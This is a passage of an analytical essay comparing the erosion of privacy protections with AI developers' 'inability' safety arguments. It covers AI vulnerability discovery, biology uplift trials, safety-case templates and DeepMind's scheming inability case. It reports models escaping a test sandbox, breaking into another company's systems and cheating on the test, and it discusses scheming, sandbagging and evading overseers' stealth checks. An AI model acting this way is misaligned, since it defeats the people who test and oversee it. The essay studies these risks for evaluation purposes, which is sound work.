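Alito argued from cost but gave no figures. Bankston and Soltani supplied them, putting an FBI agent's pay and benefits at about $50 an hour. Following a car covertly takes about five agents in five cars, and each car costs roughly $5 an hour to run, so the total is $275 an hour. With a beeper, two agents in one car can follow it for $105 an hour, plus four hours of agents' time to install and remove the device. A GPS tracker needs the same four hours and a $40 monthly fee, but nobody has to follow the car. Phone companies charged police varying fees for location data, and the table gives the two that were cheapest over four weeks.

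| Method | Dollars per hour, over 1 day | Dollars per hour, over 28 days | Total dollars, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit, five cars | 275.00 | 275.00 | 184,800 |
| Beeper, one car | 113.33 | 105.30 | 70,760 |
| GPS tracker | 10.00 | 0.36 | 240 |
| Phone tracking, AT&T | 5.21 | 1.19 | 800 |
| Phone tracking, Sprint | 1.25 | 0.04 | 30 |

Over 28 days, the five-car tail costs 2.6 times as much as the beeper, and the beeper costs 295 times as much as GPS. This matches the Court's decisions to allow the beeper on public roads and object to GPS. Bankston and Soltani therefore proposed a rule of thumb that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of the same surveillance to a tenth or less. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

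Their figures also show where the rule would start to apply. Beeper tracking for *h* hours costs 105*h* + 200 dollars, while GPS costs 240 dollars for any period up to a month. The ratio reaches ten when

$$\frac{105h + 200}{240} = 10$$

which gives about 21 hours. A full day of GPS tracking would just trigger the rule, but six hours would not, because GPS would then be only about 3.5 times cheaper. Alito also thought short-term tracking acceptable. In *Chatrie*, however, the Court refused to set any minimum period for phone location data, partly because judges would have to guess where the line fell.

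The rule's main attraction is that it relies on facts anyone can check. The usual test depends on what privacy society expects, and Kerr objects that very few people know how common a given kind of surveillance is. A cost ratio also lets people decide how large a change should matter before a particular case gives them a reason to prefer one answer. A developer who claims that nobody could get a model to cause harm within a stated budget needs a similar figure for how far the cost can fall before the claim no longer holds.

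But how well a cost rule works depends on its choice of costs and starting point. Bankston and Soltani left out equipment and counted only the cost of acquiring location data, not of reading it, which is where AI may save the most. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an online essay about how AI will change expectations of privacy, suggests that if language models can review phone records at a small fraction of the current cost, police might find it worthwhile to look at a hundred times as many. The tenfold rule, as Bankston and Soltani calculated it, would not reflect that change at all.

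The rule could also miss a gradual decline in cost, because it compares each technique with the previous generation. If three new techniques arrived in turn, each costing a fifth as much as the last, none would trigger the rule, even though surveillance would end up costing 1/125 of what it did at the start. Comparing costs with those on a fixed date would solve this, but someone would have to choose the date.

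### Accepting the exposure

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* expresses doubt that rules will hold for long. It predicts that governments worried about terrorism or war will adopt mass surveillance for the most urgent purposes, and that less urgent uses will follow. When something once hidden becomes widely known, people can accept it, use the knowledge to exclude others, or agree to act as if they didn't know.

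The essay's main example is sexual orientation. In 2018 Wang and Kosinski trained a neural network to guess it from dating photographs. The network was right about 80% of the time and human judges about 60%, where random guessing would have scored 50%. Critics attributed much of the result to styling choices, which people can change. The author thinks greater openness helped make being gay acceptable in America, because people discovered how many ordinary people were gay. A school that wanted to expel its gay pupils could use the same information.

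Acceptance therefore depends on other changes. The author wants officials who misuse surveillance to face surveillance themselves, more tolerance of harmless deviance, and laws that better match how people behave. If most drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 miles an hour, a system that tracks every car will identify most drivers as offenders. The author likes pretended ignorance least but concedes that anti-discrimination law relies on it. An employer can often tell an applicant's race but must decide as if they couldn't.

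One reader replied that opinions people share proudly today may be taboo in 15 years, when the record will still exist. Another did not trust governments, least of all the American one, to use the technology sanely. Even in a tolerant society, acceptance can help only when the harm comes from other people's disapproval. It would not have helped Ella, whose former partner kept finding her after she moved, because he was a danger to her whatever anyone else thought.

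### Whether obscurity deserves protection

Press advocates complain that obscurity also protects the government. In *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*, Davis (2001) examined more than 60 lower-court opinions that relied on the 1989 ruling about FBI rap sheets. That ruling treated information as either about the government or about individuals. Davis objected that many records are about both, since people deal with the government every day, and found that courts almost always withheld these too. One court said it would give little weight to the public interest without compelling evidence that the agency was breaking the law, but a reporter may need the records to get that evidence.

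Davis also repeated a puzzle from Harry Hammitt, a specialist in freedom of information. A news organisation can legally compile courthouse records into a searchable database, but when the government builds the same database, the contents become private. Davis warned that if courts keep reasoning this way, the public will see less of the government's work as agencies computerise more of it.

Defenders of a legal right to obscurity reply that people need obscurity to speak freely, join protests and form close relationships without creating a record that others can use against them. They concede that people can also use it to hide misconduct. They would therefore impose duties on those with the power to expose others, including governments, large platforms and data brokers. They favour many specific rules over one general right, such as a ban on facial recognition and the single-request removal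 system proposed for victims like Ella.

They also argue that the law overlooks small losses, because judges and legislators who consider each new exposure separately tend to find it too minor to act on. But what is minor for most people can be disastrous for a few, as a published home address was for Ella. People also get used to each exposure, and the next one builds on it. This is a serious problem for any test that depends on what society expects, because a company that accustoms people to tracking also lowers their expectations.

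Davis makes the stronger argument about the 1989 rule, which often keeps records from the people best placed to hold an agency to account. But the defenders' case doesn't depend on that rule. A reporter investigating a Canadian tribunal can read its published decisions on its own website, and keeping them out of Google hinders only people who weren't looking for them. The conflict is harder to avoid when one document exposes both a private person and an official. A plea agreement, for example, can expose both an informant and the prosecutor's bargain.

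### How long the repairs took

The federal courts' redaction rule took effect about nine years after the judiciary began moving case files onto the web, and five years after Congress asked for the rule. It had no effect on copies that people had already made of older files.

In Canada the complaints began in October 2013, three months after Globe24h.com started republishing decisions, but the court did not rule until January 2017. CanLII had warned Radulescu in January 2014 that a court had ordered the parties in one decision to be kept anonymous, but in May 2016 that decision was still on his site with their names.

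Surveillance law took the longest to adapt. The Court raised the possibility of different rules for mass tracking in 1983 but first acted on it in 2012. *Carpenter* followed in 2018 and *Chatrie* in 2026. By then, police had been using geofence warrants for a decade. Google's own redesign closed off its location records in July 2025, almost a year before the Court ruled in *Chatrie*, but it did not affect data the police already had.

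Part of the delay comes from how such cases reach a court. Someone has to find out about a search, have a reason to challenge it, and keep appealing. Google gave the Virginia police data on 19 people's phones. Chatrie could contest the search because the government prosecuted him, but most of the others may never have learned about it. Chatrie's case took seven years from the robbery to the ruling.

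## Telling a hard limit from a cost that can fall

The courts repaired privacy law after the old protection had disappeared. Someone judging an inability argument has to work out beforehand whether the protection it relies on could also disappear. They first have to ask what exactly stops the harm, and whether more money, attempts, tools or patience would overcome it.

Whether an obstacle is a hard limit depends on who faces it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, explains this with gates and ladders. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder is the money, skill, equipment and access the actor can use to reach it. Most actors already have some of the rungs, and AI can add others, for example by writing code or working out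 why an experiment failed. But advice can't give an ordinary person enriched uranium, so the lack of it is a hard limit for that person, at least when the only help is a chatbot. A government that already has nuclear facilities may lack the very engineering advice that a model can give.

CSIS counts a capability as dangerous only if it substantially eases a constraint that was holding an actor back on a plausible route to harm. The danger is significant if more people can cause the harm, or can cause it faster, more reliably, on a larger scale or with less risk of discovery. By this definition, a model that passes a hard chemistry exam may not be dangerous if a lack of chemistry knowledge never held back the people who want to do harm.

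### Six questions for a reviewer

The questions below cover most of what a reviewer needs to tell a hard limit from a cost that can fall. The first condenses several items from CSIS's list of what an evaluation should measure.

1. Who is trying to do what, and what stops them? The answer should name a step and a missing resource. "Biological weapons are hard to make" gives a reviewer nothing to check.
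2. What would happen if they had ten times the money, attempts or time? It's worth considering each separately, because an attacker may be short of one and have plenty of the others.
3. Could a tool, a second model or a hired expert supply what is missing?
4. Is there a way round? An attacker who can't break a cipher may find a mistake in the software that implements it.
5. Who has actually tried to get past the barrier, with which model and how much effort?
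6. Who is making it cheaper to get past, including people with good reasons for doing so?

A barrier is friction if extra resources, a better tool or a workaround would defeat it. The reviewer should then ask how much defeating it would cost today and how fast that cost is falling. If nobody knows whether the barrier can be defeated, the reviewer should treat it as friction, since the developer bears the burden of proof. Friction can still support an inability argument, because a claim that no actor of a stated kind could cause the harm within a stated budget stays true as long as the cost is above that budget.

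The arithmetic is simple. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of one success is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

A hard limit makes *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, zero, so reducing *c*, the resources each attempt takes, changes nothing. Friction leaves *p* above zero, so success becomes feasible for more people when *c* falls or *p* rises, and a better AI model can both lower *c* and raise *p*.

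### Software defences that held and defences that didn't

Computer security offers a recent example of attacks becoming easier to carry out. In April 2026 Anthropic described what Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model released only to selected partners, could do to widely used software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warned that some defences make an attack tedious but not impossible, and that models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They think defences that work mainly by making attacks tedious may become considerably weaker.

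Their search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows roughly how much such a search costs. They put the source code on an isolated system, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code and experiment. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they pointed each run at a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 and found several dozen problems. The most serious had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would let a stranger crash an OpenBSD machine over the internet.

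The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be, so the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure. In the formula, *c* was about $20 and *p* about one in a thousand. The flaw had stayed hidden because nobody had looked hard enough at the right lines of code, and more attempts could always have overcome that. Discussing a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, Carlini and colleagues similarly point out that a model can check even the files people skip because they assume someone else must have looked. The few very revealing documents among thousands of paper court files were protected in much the same way until software could read all the files.

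The need for skill also turned out to be a barrier that the model could lower. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it one evening for a way to take over a remote computer, and had a working attack the next morning. Professional testers said that some of the attacks it wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

Software users also depend on friction when a company publishes a fix, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone who hasn't installed it is safe only until somebody builds an attack, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It picked out 40 that looked usable and built working attacks for more than half of them. One of the more complicated attacks took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

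The kernel's defences held up better against attacks from outside. The model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't turned any into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's several layers of defence. The model did succeed from inside, where the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine and wants full control. In nearly a dozen cases it gained that control by combining two, three or four flaws.

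Several thousand failures can't establish that the defence against remote attack is a hard limit. Suppose the model made 3,000 independent attempts at $20 each, the average for OpenBSD. If its success rate were one in a thousand, it would have had only a 5% chance of failing every time, so its rate is probably lower. But a rate of one in ten thousand would fit the result quite well, and a success would then cost $200,000 on average, which is far too much for a hobbyist but very little for an intelligence agency. Real scans aren't independent, and a model that keeps failing in the same way might never succeed, though a better model might. Anthropic's previous model had a success rate near zero at building attacks unaided, and its failures would have made several of the defences that Mythos Preview defeated look solid.

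One of the kernel's defences shows how hard it is to tell from a barrier's name whether it is a hard limit. It places the kernel's code and data at random locations in memory, so an attacker who can alter memory doesn't know what they are altering. Carlini and colleagues list this among the hard barriers that remain important. But they also describe the model using a second flaw to find out where everything was, which made the first flaw useful again. The defence is close to a hard limit for someone who has found only one flaw, but an attacker who can find flaws easily only needs to find another.

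Trying an attack can also reveal more than studying the design. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw after reading the code, because a standard protection seemed to prevent an attack. When the model built one, they learned that the protection didn't cover that part of the program.

### Laboratory skill

In biology, the barrier people mention most often is practical skill. A model can explain a laboratory procedure, but someone still has to carry it out, and a beginner may fail even with good instructions. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. They disagree about how much protection this barrier gives.

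*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

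The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would turn up about three times in four. So few people completed the tasks that the results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

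The AI group did somewhat better on other measures, with higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling the results from all five tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

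The internet group's results matter as much as the comparison for judging the barrier itself. Five untrained people in that group completed the core tasks in eight weeks without any AI. Inexperience is therefore not a hard limit, although it was enough to stop more than nine in ten. The organisers made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. They also made it harder in some ways, because participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and a real attacker would do both.

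*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. The researchers randomly gave half of them an OpenAI model. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. An earlier version of the model, which participants could talk to and show things on video, repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

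Participants could talk to an earlier version of the model and show it things on video. It kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none.

AI helped much more clearly on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Access to AI raised their accuracy a little more than threefold, from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They randomised only part of the study. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so people who learn to use them well could gain more.

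*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) draws the usual conclusion from such results, that AI helps mainly with digital work while physical work remains a substantial barrier. Others think this overstates the importance of practical skill. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide a motivated person through developing a biological weapon. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak object to treating all laboratory know-how as one thing. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

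The trial of 153 novices offers some support for Jia and colleagues. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group succeeded at it. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, which begins with choosing materials and a method on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's notebooks and chat transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* to see what had gone wrong. The original analysis had credited 56 people with requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Those 29 may have been more skilled than the rest, so the same advice might not have helped everyone as much. But bad advice from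 the models clearly caused some failures that looked like clumsiness, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

Better tools may weaken the barrier further. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI model wrote instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA correctly, without the need for manual skill. Specialist biology software also used to require an expert. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could choose suitable programs and sometimes run them, though not consistently. Judgement is still difficult for models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test by the company Gamow Labs, gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what to do next. The best two agents met about 41% of the criteria, which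 were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed, so better elicitation might fix this kind of failure.

A developer could reasonably use the 2025 trial to claim that most novices using models from that summer would fail to complete this work in eight weeks. The trial can't support a claim about trained biologists, who were not in it, or about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Evidence of this kind also arrives slowly. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the results came out the following February.

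In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The pooled estimate from 2025 makes a fivefold effect unlikely for the models tested. A reviewer can compare the next trial's result with the fivefold figure, although the link between that figure and outbreak risk is the forecasters' opinion.

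Getting materials is a separate barrier, and partly a legal one. A model can't supply DNA, and companies that make it to order can screen what customers ask for. CSIS notes that the US government issued a screening framework in 2023 but had not finished an update due in August 2025. An inability argument that relies on screening holds only if other people keep doing it.

### How far the comparison with privacy holds

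No official was responsible for keeping court files hard to find, so nobody had to approve or answer for the change when they became easy to find. Nobody is responsible for keeping laboratory work difficult either. Both groups in the 2025 trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and a person who posts a video on sterile technique is presumably trying to help students. Software is a partial exception, because developers do maintain the Linux kernel's defences, but old flaws had stayed hidden because finding them was tedious, and nobody was responsible for keeping it that way.

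The protection also disappeared as a side effect of work with other aims. The federal courts built electronic filing to handle documents. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy; Anthropic did not train the model specifically for it. OpenAI created the test of 100 routine laboratory tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* to make its models more useful to scientists. A reviewer who looks only for attempts to build weapons would miss most of the work that makes weapons easier to build.

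Nobody could recall the copies of court records that data brokers and Globe24h.com had made, and published AI models can't be recalled either. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of advanced AI tools for biology in which 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. They also describe Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers retrained it on 110 such viruses and restored a modest ability to work with them. Leaving out the data had only made that ability harder to obtain, and once the model was public, its developers had no way to make it harder still.

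The two cases differ in other ways, some of which favour the developer. A developer can measure a model before releasing it. The courts could have checked their files for Social Security numbers before putting them online, but an outside group did so years later. Measuring capable models can be dangerous, however. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped from their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and taken information that helped them cheat on the test.

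A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw access, which makes the AI case easier still. When a court takes a file off its website, anyone who has already copied the file can still use it. A user who loses access to a hosted model can't ask it anything more, though they keep whatever it has already given them, including any working attack. With an open-weight model, the developer loses this advantage completely.

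The timing of the harm makes the AI case harder. Exposure of court records hurt people one at a time, over years, so their complaints gave courts and legislators a chance to learn, and even a late repair helped those who came next. An engineered outbreak might kill a great many people before anyone had revised a threshold, so a developer can't wait for complaints to show that an inability argument has failed. One small advantage is that the prospect of a catastrophe has persuaded some developers to test in advance, whereas judges and legislators tended to find each loss of privacy too minor to act on. Hacking falls in between, since many attacks do limited damage and give defenders time to respond. The record of privacy law is therefore a closer guide for software than for biology.

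Friction also works best against people who aren't trying very hard. Keeping Canadian judgments out of search engines protected people from casual curiosity, and most of that benefit survived even if a few determined people went to the court's own site. For a catastrophic harm, one determined person may be enough. If a thousand people try and a barrier stops 99% of them, ten get through. That would be a good result for a privacy rule, but a terrible one for a claim that nobody can use a model to start an epidemic, so the AI case is harder here too. The ablest and most persistent person such a claim is supposed to cover matters more to it than the average novice in a trial.

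## Writing the claim that a model cannot do something

A developer has to decide who that ablest and most persistent person is before running any tests, because the choice determines how hard the tests need to be. A bare statement that a model can't do something hides this decision and several others. Clymer and colleagues bring them into the open by breaking an inability argument into six premises:

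1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, has listed the ways that users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that fails them can't follow any of those routes.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after training on them, for example on demonstrations by people who can do them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
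5. The model will keep failing throughout the deployment window, which is the period the decision covers, even if it learns from use or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is roughly as good at finding routes to harm as the real users and the model would be.

Only the third premise is a test result. The others are judgements about the test, the future and the testers, so a developer who reports only scores leaves out most of the argument.

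The second premise supports a conclusion only when the model fails the proxy task. Clymer and colleagues consider one route to harm in which a model earns money online and copies itself until it has substantial resources. Their example of a proxy task is using a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small jobs. Passing would prove little, since few of the many people who can open an account get rich. But a model that can't open one is unlikely to support itself online, unless a human accomplice opens the account for it. The best proxy is therefore an easy task that every version of the route requires. Their biology example, a set of questions about developing biological weapons, fits this description less well. A model might fail the questions and still help someone who already knows the answers but can't work out why an experiment went wrong.

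The last two premises are the hardest to support. A model that continues to train on its conversations might infer new steps from talking to hundreds of biology professors. Outsiders may also write better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in stages. No red team will find the best scaffolding for every task. According to Clymer and colleagues, a developer can argue that future improvements will be too small to make the model dangerous, or can watch for them and withdraw the model if necessary. A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public.

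A developer arguing that its red team is good enough also has to say who the red team is competing with, and what resources and motivation those people have.

### One branch of a cyber argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through these decisions for hacking. It starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. Following one branch of these claims from top to bottom shows how much must be true for a test score to count as evidence of safety.

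The branch starts with a risk model, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst or engineer who knows little or nothing about security. With up to $1,000 and several weeks, this person wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a water or power supply. The developer claims that the AI model can't raise this person's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

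Nobody can test that on a real power station, so the next step is to choose proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one to test finding flaws and one to test exploiting them. In each exercise the player has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system, which makes grading easy. The threshold is the score an apprentice would get without the model. To set it, the developer needs to know, ideally from an experiment, how apprentices and non-experts perform with only an internet search.

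The developer then chooses the test setting. Non-experts could attempt the exercises while chatting with the model, or the model could work as an agent, either alone or with hints from an evaluator. Both are worth testing, because an attacker with some technical skill might build an agent that does better than the attacker would by asking the model questions.

The lowest claim in the branch is a checkable result, that the model scored no higher than the apprentice threshold in a given setting. The developer supports this claim with an independent review of the test and evidence that the evaluators got the model's best performance and that the model wasn't sandbagging.

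Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters, or reasons a claim might be wrong, to steps in their argument. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete. Evaluators whose employer wants to release the model may pick exercises the model does badly on. Volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as a real attacker.

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest risk models, because a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This makes sense if the worry is that AI will make unskilled people more skilled. It works less well if the worry is that AI will increase the number of attacks. A model could leave everyone's skill unchanged but let existing criminals attack a hundred times as many targets, and the tests in the branch above wouldn't detect this. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge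 that the template needs extending to cover larger and more frequent attacks.

The branch also covers only familiar types of attack. For new types, the template relies on evidence that the developer will monitor for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises the template for attaching this evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between. Such an argument would be hard to write, because good monitoring makes a developer more likely to notice a new attack but does not affect whether the model can carry one out.

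### Bounding the claim

Companies' public statements are usually much less precise than this. In the claim "the model cannot help with serious cyberattacks", the attacker could be a teenager or an intelligence agency, "help" could include explaining what a firewall is, and "serious" has no threshold. If someone did use the model in an attack, the developer could reply that the attack wasn't serious or that the model didn't really help.

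A claim that evidence could refute has to specify at least seven things. The attacker and the budget below come from Goemans and colleagues' definitions, with "several weeks" taken to mean four weeks. The other entries are illustrative.

| Element | Example of a bound |
|---|---|
| Actor | A data analyst or engineer with no security training, working alone |
| Budget | $1,000 and four weeks |
| Attempts | 50 automated runs |
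| Tools | Web search and agent software that anyone can buy |
| Access to weights | None, because the developer hosts the model |
| Harm | Taking control of a water, power or hospital system that has current security updates |
| Period | Until 30 June 2027 |

The complete claim might read: "Until 30 June 2027, a data analyst or engineer with no security training has less than a 5% chance of using our hosted model to take control of an up-to-date water, power or hospital system within 50 automated runs. This applies to a person working alone with $1,000, four weeks, web search and commercial agent software. It holds even if the model never refuses a request."

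This sentence is awkward, but it can be tested. Suppose ten volunteers who fit the description try to take over a realistic copy of a water company's network. If each had a 5% chance, three or more would succeed only about 1% of the time, so three successes would be a good reason to abandon the claim. A break-in by a team of professionals wouldn't refute it, because the claim doesn't cover them.

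The bounds also determine how much testing the developer needs to do. In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, each run cost about $20, and at that price $1,000 buys 50 runs. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the claim requires

$$1-(1-p)^{50} < 0.05$$

which means that $p$ must be below about one in a thousand. To be 95% confident of that, a tester would need about 2,900 runs without a single success, at a cost of roughly $58,000. So even a claim about an attacker with very little money can require the developer to spend 58 times the attacker's budget.

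A claim can become out of date even if the model stays the same. If the price of a run fell to $2, the attacker could afford 500 runs, and with $p$ at one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success would rise from 5% to about 40%. A claim limited to 50 runs would then cover only $100 of the attacker's $1,000 budget. When the budget can buy more runs than the claim covers, the developer should revise the claim to include them all.

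The 5% applies to each attacker, so a developer who expects many attackers needs a much lower figure. If the weights were public, the claim would also have to cover retraining, including retraining with data and techniques that appear later.

A precise claim can also mislead if a developer chooses a weak attacker to make the claim easy to defend, then lets readers assume that it covers everybody. Goemans and colleagues' scale of attackers goes up to states that spend as much as $1 billion on an operation, and readers can infer very little about those states from evidence about a $1,000 attacker. A developer can avoid this by making a separate claim for each kind of attacker who could plausibly cause the harm, and stating which kinds it has not assessed.

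### Inability to scheme and inability to cause harm

The cyber claim concerns a person who uses a model to do damage. Some researchers also worry about scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, divide the probability of an unacceptable outcome from scheming into three factors:

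$$P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

They warn that anyone who put numbers into this formula today would very likely get them wrong. The formula is still useful because its factors multiply, so a developer who shows that any one of them is close to zero shows that the whole risk is small. Balesni and colleagues think researchers understand too little about the middle factor, whether a capable model would choose to scheme, for a safety case to rest mainly on it. The first and last factors each lead to an inability argument.

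A developer who claims *scheming inability* argues that the model can't scheme. To scheme, a model has to realise that someone with opposing goals has influence over what it can achieve. It then has to come up with a response, such as cooperating for now or avoiding oversight, and carry it out. A model that can't do this could still do harm in other ways. For example, somebody could train it to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions without it needing to understand the plan. Balesni and colleagues therefore want additional evidence, such as proof that nobody has tampered with the training data.

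A developer who claims *harm inability* accepts that the model might scheme but argues that it couldn't do unacceptable damage even if nobody tried to stop it. Tests of this claim cover abilities such as hacking, sabotaging research and persuading powerful people to take extreme actions. The claim can be limited to one use of the model. For example, a superhumanly persuasive model whose only job is to sort documents into categories has no opportunity to do harm through persuasion.

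An argument from harm inability holds even if the developer is wrong about the model's ability to deceive. But the developer has to list every ability that could lead to disaster, and the list gets longer as models become more general. The developer can show scheming inability just by showing that the model lacks a few prerequisites for scheming, but the whole argument fails once the model acquires them.

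### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published a scheming inability case in 2025, in which Phuong and colleagues argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes the logic of the case and examines it in detail.

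The case involves two capabilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, together with the ability to put that knowledge to use. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both to cause severe harm, with stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. It then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. Writing $H$ for severe harm, $S$ for stealth and $A$ for awareness, the argument is

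$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

If severe harm requires two capabilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. This argument is valid, but its conclusion can be wrong if severe harm doesn't require both capabilities or if the model has both.

DeepMind supported the first step by comparing the model with its employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. For the second step, DeepMind ran five tests of whether the model could pursue a hidden aim or influence people without being detected. It ran another eleven to see whether the model could find out about its own circumstances and change them to get a task done. The model did poorly enough for DeepMind to conclude that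 it lacked the necessary skill.

The comparison with employees makes this an unusual inability argument, because part of the case depends on a safeguard: a model needs great stealth only if someone competent is watching it. In their first notes on the case, Barrett and colleagues remarked that it was unclear whether the case was an inability argument or a control argument. The difference matters because if DeepMind's staff began approving the model's work with less scrutiny, the model would need less stealth to cause harm, and the same test results would be less reassuring.

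### What the outside reviewers found

The six members of Barrett's team each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to offset the developer's natural wish to confirm that it was safe.

Barrett and colleagues also call the evaluations thoughtful and commend DeepMind for publishing them. They say the case has a clear central claim, which avoids the harder problem of proving that the model has the right goals. They found the case more explicit about its reasoning, its reliance on tests and the ways it might fail than most public justifications for releasing an advanced model. DeepMind itself had listed several defeaters, including that a model can act faster than people can check and that commercial pressure might weaken oversight.

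DeepMind clarified what it meant by the main claim before the review began, and had a chance to comment on a draft. Barrett and colleagues describe their paper as only a first response to a published case, and suggest that other reviews could include several rounds of exchange with the developer.

The reviewers' most basic complaint is that the case never defines "severe harm". In other work, DeepMind had left the exact threshold to society. That is reasonable for deciding how much harm people should accept, but a developer can still state how much harm its own argument covers. The reviewers had to define the term themselves before they could continue, and they chose a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

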